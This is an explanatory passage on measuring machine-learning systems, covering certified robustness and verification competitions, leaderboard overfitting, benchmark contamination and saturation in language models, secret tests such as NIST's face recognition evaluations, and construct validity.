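Branch and bound has to analyse the inside of a network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead built a new classifier around an existing one. The new, smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image moves the whole set of noisy copies only slightly, so it can shift the vote by only a limited amount. The answer is certain to stay the same for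 any change smaller than this radius:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common class, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The radius limits the combined change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A single colour value could therefore change by as much as 163 of the usual 255 steps if the others stayed the same. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, each can change by less than half a step.

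The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large network. Evaluators estimate them from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit for pA. If 90 of 100 copies get the same class, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 83%, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.47. If 9,000 of 10,000 do, the radius is 0.62. A formal certificate would use an exact limit instead of Wilson's approximation, but it would still have a small chance of being wrong because of a misleading sample.

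Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier with 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, meaning that for 49% of test photographs it gave the right answer and the method certified that no alteration within that radius could change the answer. At the time, no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that released the original network would not have this guarantee. Smoothing also makes each answer slower, because the system must process many copies. Adding more noise increases σ, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers pA.

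### The networks that tools can verify

The main comparison of verification tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem had a time limit, often a minute or two. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

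The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on five groups of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
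|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The number of parameters (the values a network learns in training) is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all of VGG-16's problems, some of which changed only a single pixel. The transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had removed the problems that a basic method could easily prove. Because of this selection, the share of problems proved does not measure how robust a network is on ordinary images.

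### Can a proof be wrong?

Software can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) included 50 problems in which the designers had hidden a counterexample. The tool NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of these problems, and the tool CORA reported proofs for 18.

Rounding is another problem. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a counterexample that works on one machine may fail on another. In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 and came first on that benchmark. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking other tools' counterexamples, they counted 19 of these proofs as wrong, and NNV's score for the benchmark dropped to zero.

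Some doubtful proofs are hard to check. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may be better at these problems. But the organisers reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed most of the problems for which they could find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that separate software can check.

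### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that a system classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no allowed change alters the predicted class. If the proofs are correct, the true robust accuracy on the test images is at least this high.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks whose developers trained them to make proofs easier. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

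| Images and limit per colour value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
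| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The network may or may not be robust on images where the tool ran out of time, so the true robust accuracy in the first row is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wide network in the second row, it is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so it could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

Networks that are easy to verify are currently much less accurate on unaltered images. With the 8-step limit, the best certified result in the table is 35.5%, from a network that classifies only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. The leading CIFAR-10 model under adversarial search, described in the previous section, scores 93.6% on unaltered images, but its robustness has not been proved.

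Certified accuracy still depends on sampling. The tool proves robustness for each image separately, but the 66.0% is an average over 10,000 test images, with a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point on either side. A developer who wants a guarantee for a new photograph has to run the proof on that photograph.

### Language systems

Unlike a colour value, which can change by a tiny amount, a word can only be swapped for another word. The number of combinations grows quickly: if each word in a 20-word sentence has four possible substitutes, there are 5^20 versions, about 95 trillion. Researchers have worked on certifying classifiers against word substitutions since at least 2019, in one case using interval bounds.

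The sentence classifiers in the competition come from a benchmark called safeNLP. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. The benchmark's designers turned the problem into one about continuous numbers:

1. They wrote many altered versions of a sentence with the same meaning, using spelling changes, word changes and rewrites by a language model.
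2. A language model, Sentence-BERT, converted each version into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. The verification tool tried to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct class.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 418 of 1,080 boxes of embeddings and found counterexamples in the other 662. These results do not carry over directly to sentences, because a new rewording may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces.

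The proof also covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier and takes the output of the much larger Sentence-BERT as given. Even stating the property is difficult for a chatbot that writes its own answers, because "the class stays the same" has no obvious equivalent.

### Do these proofs cover the changes met in use?

The main objection to certified accuracy is that small changes in pixel values don't describe how images change in use. If a camera photographing a black wall beside a white one moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the pixel values along the edge change by 255 steps. That is far beyond the 8-step limit, though a person would barely notice. A proof for 8 steps covers faint sensor noise and small adversarial changes, but not this shift.

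Researchers have responded by defining the allowed changes in more meaningful terms. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, covers movements of a robot's camera. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to work out the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 properties and disproved 5.

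However, these movements are extremely small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The 5-degree rotation in ISO/IEC's example is 20,000 times as large. The limits are so small partly because the pixel ranges also allow combinations of values that no camera position would produce. As the movement grows, the ranges include more of these impossible images, and a proof becomes harder to find.

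The 2022 survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* describes how smoothing can also be adapted by using noise that allows larger changes in some directions than in others.

Another approach uses a generative network to produce the altered images. In one benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN analyses the generator and the classifier as a single network. In 2025, it proved 65 of 72 properties and disproved the other 7. A similar benchmark tests a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The benchmark's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings, so engineers can state the limits in terms they understand. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 properties and disproved one.

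These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces images of wet taxiways or faded centre lines, the proofs do not apply to those conditions. To find out how well the generated images represent real ones, developers would still have to compare them with a sample of real photographs.

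## Does a fixed test set lose its value with use?

A test set becomes harder to keep separate from training and tuning as a benchmark ages. Developers compare more and more versions of their systems on the same items, and copies of the items spread across the web and into training data. Eventually the best systems may score too close together for the test to separate them.

### Choosing the best of many systems

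Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 photographs. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 82.4%, or 1.87 standard errors too high. The developer would see a gain of 2.4 points that doesn't exist. Real versions tend to share many errors, which makes this overestimate smaller. Testing the highest-scoring version on new photographs would remove it.

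The problem grows when developers use each score to decide what to try next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where organisers publish the test inputs, keep the answers secret and show scores on a leaderboard. A competitor can climb the leaderboard without building a classifier:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
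2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's items, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 items and 1,000 random lists, the final list would score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new items. Few researchers would do this deliberately, but trying small variations and keeping whatever raises the score can have a similar effect.

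### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what the leaderboard reveals. It shows a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. The following example uses a margin of one point.

| Submission | Measured accuracy | Score shown |
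|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 90% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 90% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 92% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 92% |

The competitor can't tell that the second submission did slightly better than the first, so they can't build on a small gain that came from luck. In the attack with random lists, very few lists improve on the best score so far, so the competitor has few to combine in the vote.

Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the error of the best score shown. With k submissions and n test items, the two kinds of leaderboard compare as follows:

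- On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n).
- With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions on 4,000 items multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only about 13%.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard. This suggests that the mechanism does little harm to an honest competition. The result is weaker evidence that competitions need the mechanism, because competitors had hardly overfitted to this leaderboard.

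A competitor with several accounts can still collect extra information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to keep the error at a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both to see whether the reported progress was real. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals and had at least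 ten crowd workers judge each one. The final set had 10,000 photographs.

Every model scored lower on the new images. The table shows six of them.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
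| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' rankings hardly changed. Sampling error is only about one point on test sets of this size, so it can't explain the drops.

Newer models lost less accuracy on the new images than older models did. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If adaptation to the old test images had caused the losses, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had more years to tune them. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation could still have lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison would not detect.

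Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, selecting photographs by the share of crowd workers who agreed that each one showed the named object.

| Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 93% | +2.1 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 73% | −11.8 points |

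All the labels had passed a manual check, so a routine decision about which correct photographs to include moved scores by 14 points. However, this doesn't fully explain the main result. Workers agreed on 71% of the original photographs on average, so by this measure the third set should have been no harder than the original, yet models scored 11.8 points lower on it. This may be partly because, with only about ten workers per photograph, some doubtful photographs reached the required level of agreement by luck.

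So much reuse may have done so little damage to the rankings because researchers who build only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt suggested in 2015. Recht and colleagues add that developers may have been choosing among models too similar for the choice to matter much. In either case, the old test sets remained good for comparing models, but a model that scored 83% on one would not necessarily get 83% of similar new photographs right.

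### How test items get into training data

The developers of those classifiers generally trained them on a fixed set of images, separate from the test set. Large language models learn from vast collections of web text, which may include the test itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four common routes for this contamination:

- Software that collects web pages also copies the benchmark's files.
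- Blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions repeat the questions.
- Datasets for later stages of training contain benchmark-like questions.
- Developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores.

If a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%.

Developers can search their own training data for copies of test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, looked for any run of eight tokens (words or word fragments) that also occurred in a benchmark question, extended each match and removed documents that overlapped heavily. It found little contamination, but the method misses paraphrased or translated questions. *IronLLM* (2026) therefore also compared embeddings to catch reworded questions. It counted a match only if it also tested the same thing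 as the benchmark item, since two independently written questions on one topic can look alike.

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

### Rewritten tests and recited answers

A direct check is to change the test and see whether the score falls. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two models' scores on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, with their scores on altered versions of the same tasks from a newer benchmark, MaxxBench. The altered versions had different requirements or starting code, and new tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

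These drops could mean that the models learned the original tasks too specifically, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The ImageNet replication shows how easily a rebuilt test can become harder by accident. Testing a model that had certainly never seen the original tasks would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

The same researchers found a more specific sign on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on computer tasks and hides the tests that grade their work. Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests while solving nine of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. In a task about harmonising a melody for four voices, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Some of these rules could be good guesses, since music textbooks also give vocal ranges. An earlier study by Schaeffer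 and Räuker provides stronger evidence. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base copied a misspelling, "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

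They then recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. Two of the others lost less than 1.5 points, so a base model can score well without reproducing test items from memory.

Marking leaked items wrong probably overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The last column shows ERNIE's score on only the items it did not recite, calculated from the published figures.

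| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86–87% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it did not recite word for word. It may be good at these tasks, or it may have learned those items too. The recitations prove that the test leaked, but they don't show how much the leak raised ERNIE's score or that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also cites research showing that contamination affects models to different degrees and does not always change their ranking.

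### Saturation: the case of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score so close to the highest achievable score that it can no longer separate them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, reached this stage in about 18 months. A system solves each problem by changing the code so that it passes a set of tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and that OpenAI would stop using the benchmark.

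Faulty tests were part of the reason. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that did not appear in the problem. A system that solved everything except those 82 problems would score 83.6%, so the leading system was already close to the limit.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini reproduced parts of the problem and the exact code of the fix. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. A higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming.

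OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it soon had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a system that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that incomplete solutions could pass.

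OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so the company has an interest in which ones the industry uses. But it published examples of the faulty tests and of solutions that models recited, which others can check.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

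saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they separate, and the researchers count 0.7 or more as high. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. A test with 10,000 questions is therefore treated as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on it and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.78, which is high. With the usual standard error, the same gap would be almost five standard errors and the index would be practically zero.

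The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the usual standard error instead, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years, but this difference was not statistically significant.

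Top scores near 100% (saturation) may also mean that systems have mastered the task, if the test is sound and covers the task well.

### Publishing only the best result

A benchmark can produce misleading scores even when its questions are always new. On Chatbot Arena, people ask any question they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Ignoring ties, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time, and a model rated 11 points above should win about 52% of the time.

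Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. As with the 20 classifiers above, the highest of many uncertain scores is likely to be too high.

The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much ratings vary by chance. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

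In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by up to about 100 points, arguing that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

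Much of the disagreement comes from combining two effects, real improvement and luck. If one version really is better, choosing it improves the product, and its higher rating is deserved. Only the part due to luck is an error. The ratings of the identical copies had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would appear roughly 20 points too good. More votes reduce the noise, which fits LMArena's lower figure. Votes collected after the choice are unbiased, so they gradually dilute the error. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

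Singh and colleagues also argue that frequent testing gives large companies more data to train on. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

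Both sides have a stake in the argument. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

### What the remedies cost

Organisers can keep a test secret, renew it regularly or build it from a system's failures. These approaches have different costs.

| Remedy | Comparability over time | Openness | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test | Good while the test stays the same | Low, because outsiders cannot inspect the items | An independent body has to run every system |
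| Renewed test | Weak, because difficulty can change with each edition | High if organisers publish old editions | New items, and usually new labels, for each edition |
| Test built from failures | Weak, because the items depend on which system failed | High if organisers publish the items | Skilled people have to find failures, which become rarer as systems improve |

### Secret tests: NIST's face recognition evaluations

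NIST has tested face recognition software on undisclosed photographs for many years. The programme, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, now has separate branches for recognising people and for analysing images (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016).

Developers send NIST their software instead of receiving the test. For the institute's test of faces in video, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* asks them to sign an agreement, adapt their program to a standard interface, run it through a validation package and submit it in encrypted form. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, describe what happens next in the main programme:

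1. **Validation.** NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on its computers as on the developer's.
2. **Timing.** Software that is too slow goes back to the developer.
3. **Full evaluation.** NIST runs the software on the secret photographs.
4. **Reporting and publication.** NIST adds the results to a public report that covers other developers' software too.

The software may not learn from the test photographs or contact any outside server. If it tries to connect to one, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) also rules out anonymous participation, so developers cannot use a false name to hide a poor result.

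In a one-to-one test, the software rates how similar two photographs are, and a threshold determines which pairs count as a match. NIST reports results at a threshold where, for example, only one in a million pairs of different people match by mistake, and measures the false non-match rate, which is the share of pairs of the same person that the software rejects. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that software from Iris ID had a rate of 0.0108 on photographs taken at borders, or about 1 in 93 pairs. This placed it 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

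A developer may submit software only once every four months, a rule intended partly to limit tuning to the test data. That allows about 30 submissions in ten years, compared with 1,000 in the example of random answer lists. The rule also saves computing time at NIST, which pays much of the cost.

NIST must run the software on its own computers to keep the test data secret. If an evaluator tests a commercial language model over the internet, the questions go to the developer's servers, and their secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to keep or use them.

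Secrecy makes errors in the test harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because it had access to the tasks, but outside researchers cannot check NIST's photographs and labels in the same way. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks when private organisations hide some or all of an evaluation. Outsiders have to trust whoever runs a hidden test, which may be easier when that is a public body with published procedures.

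When NIST obtains a new set of photographs, it normally tests only each developer's two latest algorithms on it, so it may be unable to compare them with older ones on those photographs.

A test can become too easy even if it is kept secret. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported in August that accuracy gaps were narrowing in the evaluation that searches for one face among many. In October, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reported that newcomers would first have to reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, and they measured whether scores had converged, not whether contamination had inflated them.

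### Renewed tests

A model cannot have memorised text written after its training ended. *Uncheatable Eval* therefore tests base models on newly published text. It measures how well each model predicts the text and expresses the result as a compression rate. Better predictions allow a smaller file, because storing a word takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2 and three bits if it gave it 1/8.

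This test is easy to renew because it needs no human labels. But it measures prediction, so developers still need new test items with reference answers to measure how well a model translates or answers medical questions. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

The main difficulty with any renewed test is comparing scores across editions. If a model scores 80% this year and its successor scores 82% on next year's questions, the new questions may simply be easier. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test than on the original, despite great efforts to match the two. Organisers can rerun older models on each new edition, but only while those models remain available. They can also keep some questions from one edition to the next as a common measure, though developers may come to know those questions.

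Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating a benchmark periodically or rotating hidden subsets, and setting rules in advance for revising or retiring it. They also recommend larger tests or harder items, because a new edition with too few questions may not separate the best systems even when it is first released.

### Tests built from a system's failures

People can also search for questions that a current system gets wrong and add them to the test. Dynabench, a platform introduced in 2021, collects items this way. When developers release a better system, the search starts again, so the test stays difficult and developers get a list of specific faults to fix.

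When people build a test from questions that an existing system gets wrong, the scores are hard to interpret because they depend on which system was used. Suppose systems A and B each answer 80% of ordinary questions correctly and share half of their errors. On a test made only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on ordinary questions. Using failures from several systems reduces this bias but doesn't make the questions typical of ordinary use.

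Finding failures also takes more attempts as systems improve. A person trying ordinary questions will find a failure about once in five attempts if the system is 80% accurate, but only about once in a hundred if it is 99% accurate. Checking becomes more important too, because when a system is nearly always right, a larger share of its apparent failures will be mistakes in the reference answers. Organisers therefore need other people to confirm each failure before adding it to the test.

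## Does a good test score predict good results in use?

A hospital reads that a system found 90% of the melanomas in a test and expects it to find 90% among its own patients. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. The test measures the ability that the hospital needs.
2. The test photographs resemble those the hospital will take.
3. The average holds for every group of patients that matters.
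4. The staff, patients and equipment around the system don't change its results.

A confidence interval does not account for any of these, because it assumes that new items come from the same source as the test items and that people use the system as the evaluator did.

### Does the test measure the ability needed?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Poor construct validity is a small problem for a mole classifier, because its test is the same task it performs in use. The problem is larger for language models, which developers often describe as good at "reasoning" or "medicine" based on their scores on exam questions.

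Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose the questions, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

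| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes its items only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Takes some of its items from readily available data | a further 27.0% |
| Gives evidence that the test measures the ability | 53.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
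| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Even when a paper gave a definition, the experts considered it contested in almost half of cases. Reusing available questions can also unintentionally narrow a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on the contest would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

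These figures measure what researchers wrote about their benchmarks. A test can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, so the review doesn't show that 47% of benchmarks measure the wrong thing. The reviewers' judgements are also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different abilities should agree less. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as much as benchmarks within each label agreed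 with each other. Many safety benchmarks with the same label hardly agreed with each other.

BBQ is meant to test social bias, but its scores can also reflect reasoning ability. One question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, classification accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A company that reports only this score could therefore present better reasoning as lower bias. Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

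The scoring method also affected how benchmarks ranked models. Rankings from benchmarks that used an AI judge resembled one another more than they resembled rankings from benchmarks that tested the same ability but were scored in other ways. A buyer comparing two models might find that one wins on multiple-choice questions and the other on essays scored by an AI judge.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may agree closely because some models are better at nearly everything, even if the tests measure different abilities. Safety tests might agree weakly because safety is a broad concept with several parts. Neither pattern alone proves a benchmark invalid, but a buyer who sees high scores for both reasoning and knowledge has less independent evidence than the two labels suggest.

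In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reached a cautious conclusion about relying on such tests in law. They grouped the criticisms in about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 under nine headings, including weak construct validity, gaming and narrow scope. They cite a comparison by Blagec and colleagues of medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted help with. Most benchmarks did not match those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark.

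Eriksson and colleagues conclude that quantitative benchmarks cannot be the sole or main source of the assurances policymakers want. They see less need for standard metrics than for a standard way to judge whether a benchmark can be trusted, whereas the drafts described earlier mostly define metrics and methods. Their review selected publications that criticised benchmarks, so although it catalogues possible faults well, it is a poor guide to how common those faults are.

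### Do the test data resemble the data met in use?

An earlier section covered changes that evaluators make themselves, such as adding artificial fog. Natural distribution shift occurs when a system is used in a different hospital or country, or with a different camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets in which such a shift lowers performance. The table shows four of them.

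| Task | New conditions | Metric | Comparison score | Score under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | Classification accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in photographs | Other camera locations | Macro F1 | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Detecting heads of wheat | Another continent | Accuracy averaged over locations | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing program code | Other software projects | Classification accuracy on certain words | 75.4% | 67.9% |

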